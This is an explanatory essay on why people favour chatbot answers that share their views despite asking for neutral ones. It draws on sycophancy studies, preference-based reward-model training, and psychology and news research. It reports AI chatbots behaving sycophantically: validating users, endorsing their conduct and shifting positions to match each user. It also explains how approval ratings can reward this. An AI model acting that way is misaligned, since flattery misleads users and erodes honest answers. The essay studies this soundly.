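# Why people favour AI answers that share their views while saying they want neutral ones

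## Stated preferences, revealed preferences and what would count as a gap

When researchers ask people in general terms what they want from an AI chatbot, truthfulness and freedom from bias rank high. Yet people often rate actual chatbot answers higher when those answers support views they already hold. Psychologists have observed a similar preference for agreement in other settings, including confirmation bias (the tendency to seek, believe and remember what supports one's existing view) and homophily (the tendency to associate with others like oneself). The mismatch matters in practice because developers use people's ratings and choices to train chatbots, so the kinds of answers people rate highly tend to become more common.

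Suppose a woman who favours stricter gun laws asks a chatbot whether the United States should tighten them, and says she wants an unbiased answer. She reads three replies: a case for tighter laws, a case against, and a balanced answer, which presents the main opposing positions without taking one. She strongly approves of the case for, approves of the balanced answer and disapproves of the case against. Her ratings seem to contradict her request, but whether they do depends on what she took each reply to be and on what her request and ratings measure.

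### Three measures of what people want

A stated preference is what a person says she wants when someone asks in general terms. The woman's request for an unbiased answer is one, and so is a tick beside "politically neutral" in a survey. Stated preferences can cover things a person has never encountered, including chatbots that don't exist yet, and they record what she is prepared to defend. But nothing in a survey stops her from asking for an answer that is unbiased, brief, warm and complete. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), summarising older work in economics and marketing, notes that such reports tend to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable responses. People are also not especially good at describing what they want. In the experiments of *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), subjects conveyed their preferences to an AI more effectively by making choices than by writing descriptions.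 Many didn't recognise which method suited them and handed their decisions to the less accurate agent.

A revealed preference is one inferred from what a person chooses or keeps using. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938 as a way to infer what consumers want from what they buy. For chatbots, the relevant choices are which of two systems to talk to, or whether to come back next week. A choice forces a trade-off, which a survey question does not. But it shows only which of the available options the person preferred, given what they believed about them. For example, someone who buys ordinary coffee in a jar labelled "decaffeinated" has not shown that they prefer caffeine.

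An approval rating is a score that a person gives to a particular answer or chatbot after seeing it. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked people how far they agreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response" and converted the five possible replies into scores from 0 to 1. On that scale, the woman's ratings are 1 for the agreeing answer, 0.75 for the balanced one and 0.25 for the opposing one. Ratings tie a reaction to a specific text, but they do not show which answer she would pick if she could have only one, or whether she would use the chatbot again. Liking an answer also affects how people reply to other questions about it. Stray and colleagues asked separately about approval, bias, fairness and whether the answer included the rater's own view, and the replies correlated so strongly that the researchers treat them as measures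 of a single thing. Someone who marks an answer as "fair" may mostly be reporting that she liked it.

Some common measures fall between stated and revealed preferences. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked participants how likely they were to return to a chatbot for similar questions. A person's forecast of their own choice is better evidence about use than a quality rating, but weaker than a record of who came back.

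### Agreeing answers and sycophantic ones

An agreeing answer supports the view the user already holds, whether or not that view is right. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user when this is not warranted. An answer can agree without being sycophantic, as when a chatbot confirms a correct sum. Sycophancy is harder to identify on a question like gun control, because no fact settles how strict the laws ought to be. One reasonable sign of it would be a chatbot that argues for stricter laws to a user who supports them and against them to a user who opposes them, when only the users' opinions differ.

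Researchers have measured quite different things under the name "sycophancy". *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreement with false claims, endorsement of a user's conduct in a personal conflict, support for existing political views, and failure to question how a user has framed a situation. A reply can be sycophantic even when it contradicts the user's literal words. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers "You did what's right for you".

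A chatbot's tendencies to validate users and to accept their framing do not always vary together. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed one chatbot to be mildly sycophantic and another strongly so. Both validated users in about 94% of replies on a set of social questions, but the strong version accepted the user's framing in 72% of replies and the mild version in 59%. Two studies of "sycophancy" may therefore have tested rather different chatbots.

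### Three situations that share one name

The woman's ratings fit at least three explanations of her thinking, and writers on the subject tend to call each of them a gap.

She may be in *knowing conflict*, where she sees that the case for tighter laws is one-sided, still says she wants neutral answers, and chooses the one-sided answer anyway. Only this case is a clear conflict between what she says and what she does. To establish it, a researcher needs to record both her choice and her perceived bias, meaning how slanted she judges each answer to be, and find that she chose an answer she had already marked as slanted.

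Or she may want a neutral answer and mistake the agreeing one for neutral, which is *mistaken neutrality*. Her choice then follows her stated preference, and the error is in her perception, as with the mislabelled coffee. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that this happens. It reports three experiments with 3,285 people on political topics, including gun control. Participants first recorded their support for gun control and how certain they were, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*. They later viewed sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeing ones as highly biased.

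Cheng and colleagues report something similar for personal advice, where participants "frequently" described sycophantic models as objective, fair or honest. But the preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), found mentions of objectivity in only 7% of written comments on the sycophantic chatbot and 8% of those on the chatbot that pushed back, with no significant difference. The percentages are low because nobody had asked about objectivity. Still, participants brought it up about as often when the chatbot took their side as when it pushed back.

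The last possibility is *regretted liking*, where she enjoys the agreement in the moment but would not endorse it on reflection. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback on conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Conversations that they flagged because they could distort users' beliefs, or because users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions, drew thumbs-up at a higher rate than average. The rate fell well below average when there were signs that users had acted on such help, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted, and these users often voiced regret ("it wasn't me"). But when users had adopted false beliefs, the rate stayed above average and most of them went on believing, which looks more like a failure to notice than regret. The study also compared different conversations,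 so it does not show one person changing her mind. To show that, a researcher would have to ask the same people again later.

### The test for a real gap

A study can show a gap only if it measures both the stated preferences and the ratings or choices of the same people, for the same attribute. Many studies measure only one of the two.

Showing that people contradict their stated preferences requires measuring what they say and what they choose in the same people. Suppose that 60% of one sample say they want neutral answers, and that 40% of another sample choose answers that agree with them. Even if the two samples match perfectly, the 40% who chose agreement could be people who would not have asked for neutrality, so there may be no contradiction. Real samples also differ in country, recruitment and survey year, which makes the comparison even less reliable.

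Naveed and Fain's "accuracy-approval gap" shows the limits of this kind of evidence. They randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy topics with one of four versions of a chatbot. On a five-point scale of respectfulness, the version told to put accuracy ahead of agreement averaged 3.66, and the strongly sycophantic one averaged 4.47. The evidence for what people say they want comes from an international survey by other researchers, in which people mentioned truthfulness more than any other value. The accuracy figures come from benchmark tests, so they don't measure the accuracy of what the chatbots said in those conversations. Naveed and Fain write that their result does not mean participants knowingly preferred incorrect answers, that they cannot directly assess whether users would prefer less accurate replies, and that their design cannot separate the effect of agreement from the effect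 of tone. The experiment is decent evidence about approval, but it doesn't show whether any participant went against their own stated wishes.

Because the stated and revealed preferences must concern the same attribute, a choice contradicts a wish for neutrality only if the person passed over a neutral answer. Rathje and colleagues found that people chose sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones, but someone who wants neutrality can consistently make that choice if no neutral answer is available. Cheng and colleagues likewise compared chatbots that endorsed the user's actions with chatbots that disapproved of them. They had no neutral condition, and found that people often read "neutral" replies as quiet approval.

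Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) come closest to a full test in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. They reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people marked how important seven qualities of AI answers were to them and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. The priorities and ratings therefore come from the same people, but it was harder to ensure that both concerned the same quality. The researchers first measured each quality by features of the text, such as the number of figures and capitalised words for "factual and informative". On these measures, people who gave a quality higher priority did not reward it detectably more; the average coefficient was 0.08 points on a 100-point rating scale. When they instead measured each quality by how strong *other* participants had perceived the answer's model to be on it, the coefficient rose to 0.93. Part of that rise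 may come from averaging over many raters, which removes noise. Still, a researcher could have concluded that people's priorities hardly matter to their ratings or that people broadly mean what they say, depending on whether they used only the text features or only the perceptions.

PRISM has no question about neutrality and no record of whether an answer agreed with the rater's opinions, so it cannot settle the woman's case, but two of its seven qualities are related to these. Beforehand, people gave "reflects my values or cultural perspectives" an average importance of 54 out of 100, the lowest of the seven. When they later rated their reasons for choosing a favourite answer, it averaged 67 and was the only quality whose average rose. "Summarises multiple viewpoints" fell from 76 to 66. These changes are suggestive at most, because participants could mark a reason as not applicable, which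 leaves conversations where values played no part out of the average, and because the reasons they gave afterwards are also self-reports.

### What training and testing record

Of this evidence, chatbot developers mostly collect ratings and choices. Preference data are records of which of two or more model answers people preferred. Developers use these records to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. (Sharma and colleagues call it a preference model.) The usual version gives each answer a score and bases its predictions only on the difference between two scores. It predicts an even split when the scores are equal, and that about 73% of people will prefer the higher-scoring answer when the difference is one point. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to make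 high-scoring answers more likely. Current training adds other signals, such as data generated from written specifications of good behaviour, but human feedback remains central.

Such a record shows which answer won, but usually not why. If the woman picks the answer that agrees with her because she believes it is neutral, her choice is recorded the same way as that of someone who knowingly wanted agreement. The reward model can also learn to favour any feature that winning answers tend to have. In PRISM, the strongest such feature was length, which the survey had never mentioned. Chen and colleagues found that, among answers to the same prompt, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher.

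An A/B test comes later, when a new version is nearly ready. The company gives the old version to one randomly chosen group of users and the new version to another, then compares the results. Because users are assigned at random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes small pre-launch tests that measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Usage patterns are revealed preferences in the proper sense, but the outcomes OpenAI lists do not include what those users would have said they wanted.

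### Reading an effect size

A difference is "statistically significant" if it would be unlikely to arise by chance alone, and in a large enough sample even a trivial difference can be significant. An effect size measures how big the difference is. Cohen's *d*, the usual effect size for comparing two groups, is the difference between their averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores (the pooled standard deviation). By a rough convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

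*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports average trust of 5.49 for a balanced chatbot, 5.17 for one that reinforced the user's opinion and 4.56 for one that opposed it, with standard deviations between 0.67 and 0.82. The difference between the balanced and opposing chatbots is 0.93 and the pooled standard deviation is about 0.73 (assuming equal group sizes), so *d* is roughly 1.3. If scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the balanced group would report more trust than a random member of the opposing group about 82% of the time. Between the balanced and reinforcing chatbots, *d* is about 0.4 and the figure drops to 61%. The groups seem to have had fewer than 30 people each, and at that size a *d* of 0.4 is compatible with no real difference.

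Many studies instead report differences in raw scale points. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy raised ratings of answer quality in live conversations by 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. Naveed and Fain found that satisfaction was 0.64 points lower on a five-point scale for the accuracy-first chatbot than for the unmodified one. Telling which effect was larger requires knowing how much individual scores varied in each study.

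## Why agreement appeals: findings from psychology and the news

The woman who favours stricter gun laws could have several reasons for giving her highest rating to the answer that agrees with her. She may be protecting a belief, or she may like a chatbot that resembles her. She may think her own view is the neutral one. Or she may reason, sensibly, that a source she believes is right on this question is probably a good one. Psychologists and economists developed these explanations well before today's chatbots existed, mostly from studies of news, strangers and written evidence. More than one can be true of the same person, but the explanations differ on whether she is making a mistake and on what would change her rating.

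### Confirmation bias

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, recruited 24 undergraduates who supported capital punishment and 24 who opposed it. Each student read two studies that the researchers had made up. One seemed to show that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One tracked murder rates over time and the other compared states, and the researchers varied which method went with which conclusion. The students then rated how well each study was carried out.

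Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure with 118 people online in 2014. In both experiments, supporters and opponents each thought the study that agreed with them was the better one:

| Average quality rating (−8 to 8) | Study finding deterrence | Study finding none | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters, 1979 | 1.5 | −1.6 | 3.1 |
| Opponents, 1979 | −2.1 | −0.3 | −1.8 |
| Supporters, 2014 | 4.02 | 0.78 | 3.24 |
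| Opponents, 2014 | −0.56 | 2.25 | −2.81 |

The original students read about each study in two stages. After seeing only the results, supporters and opponents both reported shifting slightly towards what the study had found. After then reading about its methods, along with criticisms and replies, both groups reported holding their initial views more strongly, whichever study they had read. The extra detail seems to have given them reasons to dismiss the study they disliked.

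Lord and his co-authors concluded that mixed evidence drives the two sides further apart. That conclusion has held up less well than their findings on how people rated the studies. Everyone in the 1979 experiment read both studies, so there was no control group, and the students estimated their own changes of mind. When Guess and Coppock randomly varied how much evidence people saw for each side, people moved in the direction of the evidence, whatever their initial views. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, had already found that genuine polarisation after mixed evidence occurs, but infrequently. So people can rate a text poorly and still learn from it, and a low approval rating for a chatbot answer that opposes a user's views would not show that the user ignored it.

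Those experiments gave people no choice about what to read. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) pooled 91 studies that let people choose, usually from a list of titles or summaries that supported or challenged something they already believed or had done. Across just under 8,000 participants, the average preference for supporting material was *d* = 0.36, or odds of about 1.92 to 1. At those odds, roughly 66 in 100 people choosing between two articles would take the one that agreed with them.

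The preference varied with the circumstances. It was 0.51 on issues that touch people's enduring values, such as abortion, and 0.24 on other issues. It was 0.69 among people who scored high on closed-mindedness and 0.11 among those who scored low, though each figure rests on only six groups. When opposing material was more useful for a task, such as preparing for a debate, the preference reversed to −0.39. That result comes from only 11 of the 300 groups in the analysis, but it makes sense, because a user who wants to know what her opponents will say has a reason to ask a chatbot for the other side's case.

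Hart and colleagues attribute the pattern to two motives, defending one's views and being accurate, and judge the first to be stronger. The preference for agreement was smaller when participants' answers were not anonymous (0.32 against 0.45), and the researchers suggest that people were trying to look unbiased. This would matter for surveys about neutrality, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for the other factors. The analysis also left out studies of how much people liked material they had already read, so the 0.36 figure is evidence about what people choose to read but little evidence about approval ratings.

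### Liking those who are similar

People also tend to like others who resemble them. McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001), in *Birds of a Feather*, reviewed research on social networks and found that friends, spouses and colleagues resemble each other in traits including race, age, religion and education. Part of this similarity arises because people mostly meet others who live and work near them, so network data alone can't show how much of it comes from preference.

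In 1961 the psychologist Donn Byrne tested whether people prefer those who share their views even when they have never met them. He asked students for their opinions on 26 topics and later showed each of them a questionnaire supposedly completed by a stranger, which he had filled in to match or contradict the student's own answers. Students liked the stranger much more when the answers agreed with theirs. They also judged that stranger more intelligent, better informed and more moral, on no evidence except the shared opinions.

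Byrne and Nelson (1965) then fitted a line to results from several such experiments. On a scale of attraction from 2 to 14, they estimated

attraction = 6.62 + 5.44 × (proportion of opinions shared).

A stranger who agreed on nothing would get a liking score of 6.62, one who agreed on half the topics 9.34, and one who agreed on everything 12.06. The score depended on the proportion of shared opinions rather than their number. This implies that users might like a chatbot a little more with each extra point of agreement, even if no single point matters much to them.

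In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) tested whether any of this carries over to machines. They selected 48 people with either dominant or submissive personalities and had each work through a problem with a computer that communicated only in text. Some computers wrote in confident assertions and others in tentative suggestions. People preferred the computer whose manner matched their own.

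This evidence is useful because the computer matched users in manner rather than opinion, so they could not have preferred it merely for taking their side. But the experiment was small, and other studies have not always reproduced its result. In 2000 Isbister and Nass found that people tended to prefer an on-screen character whose personality complemented rather than matched theirs. The evidence that people like those who share their opinions is stronger but harder to interpret, since Byrne's students may have liked the agreeing stranger because they thought the stranger was right.

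### Taking one's own view for the neutral one

The psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward used the term "naive realism" for the belief that one sees the world as it is. Someone who believes this may not think of herself as having a side. She expects other reasonable people to agree with her once they have the facts, and when they don't, she suspects that they are ignorant, irrational or biased.

In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) found that pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students each thought the same news coverage favoured the other side. The researchers showed 144 students American television reports on the 1982 massacre of civilians in Beirut's refugee camps. Of these students, 68 were pro-Israeli, 27 were pro-Arab and the rest had mixed or neutral views. Pro-Arab students thought that 42% of the references to Israel were favourable and 26% unfavourable, while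 pro-Israeli students thought that 16% were favourable and 57% unfavourable.

Whether people see an article as biased also depends on who they think wrote it. Gunther and Liebhart (2006) gave partisans an article about genetically modified food and varied the supposed author. Partisans saw the article as biased against their side when told that a journalist wrote it, but not when told that a student did. It is unclear how this extends to chatbots, since one user may see a chatbot as an authority and another may see it as a tool.

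Naive realism implies that, of the three replies, the woman will see the balanced one as tilted against her and the agreeing one as fair. The Beirut experiment supports only the first prediction, because nobody in it watched coverage that openly took their side. Rathje and colleagues found that users saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased, which is more direct evidence for the second.

If this explanation is right, people on both sides who sincerely say in surveys that they want neutral answers may each want something the other would call biased. Their identical survey responses would hide a disagreement about what neutrality is.

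### Inferring quality from agreement

Favouring sources that share one's views can be rational. In *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro showed that someone who cares only about accuracy, and who reasons correctly from what she knows, will still rate a source more highly when it agrees with her.

Suppose a user is 80% sure that a claim is true. She consults a source that she thinks is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or poor (right 50% of the time). A good source will agree with her if the claim is true and the source is right, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or if the claim is false and the source is wrong, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. So a good source agrees with her 74% of the time, while a poor one agrees 50% of the time.

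If the source agrees, the chance that it is good rises from 50% to 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50), or about 60%. If it disagrees, the chance falls to 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50), or about 34%. Five agreements in a row, on separate claims that she is equally sure of, would raise the chance to about 88%.

The size of the effect depends on how sure she is. At 50%, she has no opinion for the source to agree with, so she can't judge its quality from its answer. At 99%, agreement raises her estimate of the chance that the source is good to about 64%, and disagreement lowers it to about 18%. She trusts the source that agrees because, given what she believes, it is more likely to be right, and this reasoning doesn't involve vanity or discomfort.

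The effect in the example disappears if she can look up the truth. A source that turns out to have been right then has a 64% chance of being good, and one that was wrong has a 17% chance, whatever she believed beforehand.

Or suppose she realises that a third kind of source simply repeats her opinion, and she thinks all three kinds are equally likely. Before hearing an answer, she gives the source a one-in-three chance of being good. After it agrees with her, the chance is 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50 + 1), still about 33%. Agreement is no longer a sign of quality, because the flatterer always agrees. Her reasoning worked for a newspaper, which prints the same article for every reader, but it can fail with a chatbot that has just read her opinion in her question.

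Gentzkow and Shapiro used this argument to explain why news outlets slant their reporting. A newspaper that wants a reputation for accuracy has a reason to print what its readers expect, even if slanting leaves everyone worse off. The incentive weakens when readers have independent evidence of the truth. In *Ideology in the News*, a summary of their work, they add that people judge like-minded outlets to be more accurate and trustworthy than the ones they disagree with, so people do not see themselves as giving up quality when they choose them.

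Reasonable inference probably can't explain everything in the selective-exposure studies, though. If agreement were mainly a clue to quality, people should prefer agreeing material less strongly when they already know the source is an expert. Hart and colleagues found the reverse, with a preference of 0.41 when the agreeing material came from an expert and zero when it came from a novice or peer. By the same reasoning, people who are surer of their views should care more about agreement, yet the preference was 0.23 among people with high confidence and 0.45 among those with low confidence. Both results fit better with the idea that people were defending their views, but neither is decisive. An expert can still be wrong on a particular question, and many of the studies altered people's confidence through their mood or through false feedback on their abilities, which is not the same as making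 them surer of a claim.

### What people say about news and what they read

In surveys about news, as in surveys about chatbots, people say they want neutrality. In the 2026 survey behind Reuters Institute's *Can public demand for impartial news survive platforms and polarisation?*, 45% of respondents said they preferred news from sources without a particular point of view, 22% preferred sources that share their view, and 15% preferred sources that challenge it. *Who Wants Impartial News?* (2025), which used the institute's 2020 data from 40 markets, says "most of the public" prefers impartial news. In the 2026 survey, that preference was the most common answer but not a majority. Half or more of respondents preferred impartial sources in 24 of the 48 markets, but in seven markets, several of them large countries in the Global South, the most common preference was for news that shares one's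 view.

According to the Reuters Institute, people who say they want news that shares their views are more likely to comment on news, share it, read it many times a day and pay for it. If chatbot users are similar, the people who click a thumbs-up button may like agreement more than the average user does. The news data doesn't show that chatbot users are similar, but a developer could check.

Trust in particular outlets splits along party lines in the United States. Pew Research Center's *The Political Gap in Americans’ News Sources* (2025) found that Republicans were much more likely to distrust than trust PBS, NPR and The New York Times, while they trusted and used Fox News and several conservative shows more than Democrats did. At a panel reported in the Reuters Institute's *Impartiality and personality are not opposites*, one speaker described a paradox in which audiences say they want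 impartial news but follow many creators who are open about their opinions.

Web-browsing records give little support to the idea that people mostly read news that shares their views. Guess tracked Americans' browsing in 2015 and 2016 and found, in *(Almost) Everything in Moderation*, that most people across the political spectrum had relatively moderate news diets. About a quarter of what they read came from mainstream news sites and portals.

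Wittenberg, Baum and colleagues, in *Media Measurement Matters*, compared the news sources people said they preferred with what they read. In February 2018 they asked 3,513 American adults whether they preferred Fox News, MSNBC or the Food Network, and they had the previous month's browsing records for nearly all of them. They scored each news site by the politics of the Facebook users who shared its links. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical reading), the news visits of people who preferred Fox News and people who preferred MSNBC overlapped by 0.64. Many people who preferred one of these channels were reading much the same sites as people who preferred the other.

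Here, people's stated preferences were more partisan than their behaviour, the opposite of the gap people report with chatbots. Wittenberg and colleagues suggest that people may name a favourite network partly to express their political identity. However, their question offered no neutral outlet, so it can't show whether people who ask for impartial news actually read it. A score for a whole site also doesn't measure the slant of the article someone opened.

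Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences* that research on web browsing leaves out the larger television audience. When they included it, cable television turned out to be more responsible for the partisan split in news audiences, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Mapping How People Get Their Political News*. So partisan news diets are rarer than many people feared, at least online. Because the amount of sorting depends on the medium, chatbot users may not behave like either web readers or cable viewers.

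In *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025) ran a conjoint experiment with 2,011 Americans, randomly varying several features of each option to estimate how much each feature mattered. People strongly preferred news from like-minded sources. They rated news credited to AI about as low as news from opposing sources, both on trustworthiness and on their willingness to read it. The pattern held for polarising and non-polarising issues, and regardless of people's attitudes to AI, political extremity or trust in the media.

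The result is evidence against the idea that people see AI as neutral by default. But respondents were reacting to a label on a news story. A chatbot that answers a user's own question, in a friendly tone and with some knowledge of her views, gives her much more information to judge it by, and she may well base her judgment on what it tells her.

### Predictions that separate the explanations

If *confirmation bias* is at work, people should want agreement most when their belief needs support, and their preference for agreeing answers should weaken after they read something that backs them up. If they are instead making a reasonable inference from agreement to quality, the preference should strengthen, because the extra support makes them surer of their belief and so makes agreement better evidence that an answer is good. Hart and colleagues found a weaker preference after support (0.16,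 against 0.38 when people had received neither support nor a challenge), but the difference did not appear when they analysed only the studies that had varied support experimentally. An experiment with chatbots could test this by giving some users a supportive article before they choose between answers.

*Similarity-attraction* is the tendency to favour speakers who resemble us. It predicts that users will give higher ratings to a chatbot that shares their manner or personality, even on questions where they have no opinion. The similarity must not give users a reason to think the chatbot is accurate. If it had agreed with them about politics earlier in the conversation, they might trust it on a new question because they thought it had been right before.

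Only *misjudged neutrality* predicts that people who want a neutral answer will rate the one that agrees with them as less biased, including on questions of value where no fact could show who is right. To test this, researchers have to ask people how biased an answer seems separately from whether they approve of it, then compare their responses with an independent measure of the answer's slant.

*Reasonable inference* predicts that the advantage of agreeing answers will shrink when users can check the quality of answers, or when they learn that the chatbot adjusts its answers to their opinions. This explanation applies best to questions with a true answer. There may be no true answer to how strict gun laws should be, so if people prefer agreement just as strongly on such questions as on factual ones, that preference would need another explanation.

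## What people say they want from AI models

The woman in the gun-law example asked for an unbiased answer. The most detailed evidence on how many people want this, and what they mean by it, comes from *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026), which analyses 1,500 people's written instructions for how an AI model should behave. Almost half asked for truthfulness, more than twice as many as asked for anything else. Fewer people asked for freedom from bias, and they meant different things by it.

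### Instructions in people's own words

The 1,500 people were participants in PRISM, the dataset that Chen and colleagues also used. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024) recruited them in late 2023 through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They came from 75 countries, but all answered in English, and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

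The participants imagined instructing an AI model. In two to five sentences, they described how it should always behave and what they did not want to see from it. The question did not mention truth or bias.

To quantify the answers, one researcher compared each with a list of about 50 values adapted from the ValueCompass framework. For each value, she recorded whether the person wanted it, wanted its opposite, had mixed feelings about it or did not mention it.

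| Value | Wanted it | Wanted the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 49% | 0% |
| Kindness and support | 23% | under 1% |
| Usefulness | 22% | 0% |
| Politeness | 22% | under 1% |
| Keeping people from harm | 21% | 0% |
| Multiple viewpoints | 10% | under 1% |
| Behaving like a human | 9% | 5% |
| Influencing users or being biased | 1% | 18% |

Coding these answers depends on judgement. A second researcher independently coded a tenth of them, and the two agreed only moderately, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They differed most on a few categories, including kindness and support, so the order of the values just above 20% means little. Truthfulness leads by far too much for such differences to change its rank. If anything, its 49% is low, because the researchers counted requests for honesty in a separate category, "honest", which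 drew 9%. Between 49% and 58% therefore asked for one or both.

The 18% who rejected influence are harder to interpret because the category includes both people who did not want AI to push them towards a decision and people who did not want it to be biased. Some people who asked for truthfulness also wanted "neutral" or "objective" facts, so the 18% does not measure how many people want neutrality. Word counts from the same instructions give a rough second measure. Kirk and colleagues counted "factual" 221 times and "accurate" 113 times, compared with 58 for "unbiased" and 49 each for "neutral" and "objective".

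People also don't mention everything they want when answering an open-ended question. Only 10% of participants asked for multiple viewpoints in their own words, but the same participants rated that quality's importance at 76 out of 100 on average when a survey question named it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that people may leave out whatever they take for granted. Many who never mentioned bias would presumably have objected to it if asked.

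When people are asked a different open question, truthfulness may not feature in their answers at all. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 users in December 2025 and asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. They talked about better work, more free time and financial independence, and none of the nine categories of hopes was about truth. But when asked about their worries, they most often mentioned unreliability (27%). These were volunteers who already used Claude, so their answers aren't directly comparable with PRISM's, but concern about accuracy seems to have persisted since the chatbots of 2023.

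### The same people's ratings

Before talking to any model, PRISM participants also rated how important different qualities were in a model. On average, they gave 90 out of 100 to being helpful and relevant, 89 to being factual and informative, and 87 to being well written.

Each participant then held about six conversations, some on any subject they liked, some on their values and some on a controversial topic. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the model that scored highest. Afterwards, participants rated their favourite answer on the same qualities and said how much each had mattered to their choice.

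Kirk and colleagues call the scores "contextual preferences" and avoid the economists' term "revealed preferences". The scores are approval ratings, but they partly resemble choices because participants kept talking to the model they scored highest.

The general ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons people later gave for their choices. Kirk and colleagues suggest several explanations, only some of which involve people being wrong about themselves. People may find it hard to say in the abstract what they care about, or may give answers they think suit the study. Perhaps none of the models met their wishes, or a quality such as safety didn't matter in a conversation about recipes.

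Chen and colleagues found that people favoured models that others saw as strong on the qualities they themselves prioritised. The link was specific to each quality and disappeared when the researchers paired people's priority for one quality with the models' reputation for another. But a typical difference in priority corresponded to a difference of only about one rating point, while the best and worst answers in a typical conversation were 52 points apart.

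What people say they want in general is a poor guide to which answer a particular person will like. When Chen and colleagues tried to predict which of two answers a participant would rate higher, adding personal information improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while using a better statistical model of what everyone likes improved it by 1.11. *Drift* (2025) reports similarly limited success with GPT-4 Turbo, which predicted participants' individual preferences with about 57% accuracy from their self-descriptions and stated preferences. That figure reflects both how consistent people are and how well GPT-4 Turbo interpreted their descriptions.

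Specific requests were more informative than general ones. After each conversation, participants wrote what they would change, and some asked for shorter or longer answers. Those who asked for shorter answers gave less credit for length in later conversations. People can evidently describe some of their preferences accurately, at least when they have just seen an answer and the quality is as easy to notice as length.

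Truthfulness is much harder to notice. Chen and colleagues found that people tended to rate longer answers as more "factual and informative", while the density of numbers and names made almost no difference. Because that survey item combines two qualities, participants may have reasonably judged longer answers to be more informative. But the result shows why a high rating for factuality is weak evidence that an answer was true.

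Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked this by reading 50 randomly chosen PRISM conversations. Most were about matters such as recipes, feelings or morals, and they found only 12 responses that made factual claims. Nine of those contained at least one error. In two cases, the participant had picked the option with the most mistakes. These people may well have wanted the truth and failed to spot the errors, which were mostly plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented book titles. Another participant, who asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed the correct replies as propaganda, could also have sincerely asked for truthfulness.

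Kirk, Liu and colleagues also looked at agreement in a follow-up study, *PRISM-X* (2026). In September 2025, they brought back 530 of the participants and showed them the instructions they had written two years earlier, and 92% agreed that the instructions still reflected their preferences. The participants then talked with four chatbots without knowing which was which, and rated each conversation from 0 to 100. An AI model scored the chatbots' replies from 1 to 10 on several traits, including sycophancy.

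Each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher, after adjusting for length and the other traits. The increase for specificity was about twice as large, at 4.88 points. Ratings had no detectable relation to whether a chatbot took clear positions or hedged, even though many participants had said in 2023 that they did not want AI to influence them.

People with stable stated preferences gave higher ratings to more sycophantic chatbots, which comes close to showing a gap between what people say they want and what they favour. But the analysis pooled all participants, so the people who rewarded sycophancy may not be the ones who had asked for truthful or neutral answers. The sycophantic conversations may also have been better in ways the scores for the other traits did not capture.

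### Whether people think chatbots are already neutral

PRISM does not show whether people believed that the answers they liked were neutral, but interviews give some idea of how people judge this. For *Action, Ease & Personalization* (Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), the Center for News, Technology & Innovation interviewed 53 people in India and the United States in October 2025, all of whom used chatbots at least weekly and followed current events. Many wanted unbiased information. Some worried about bias in chatbots, while others thought chatbots were less biased than other sources.

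Interviewees who trusted chatbots gave two main reasons. One American said chatbots "don't have an opinion" and so can't be biased. Others thought an answer that drew on many sources must be neutral. Only one interviewee, an American, asked how much weight the chatbot gave each source, and suggested an even split between Fox News and CNN. Few of the others had a way to tell a balanced answer from a slanted one that had many links.

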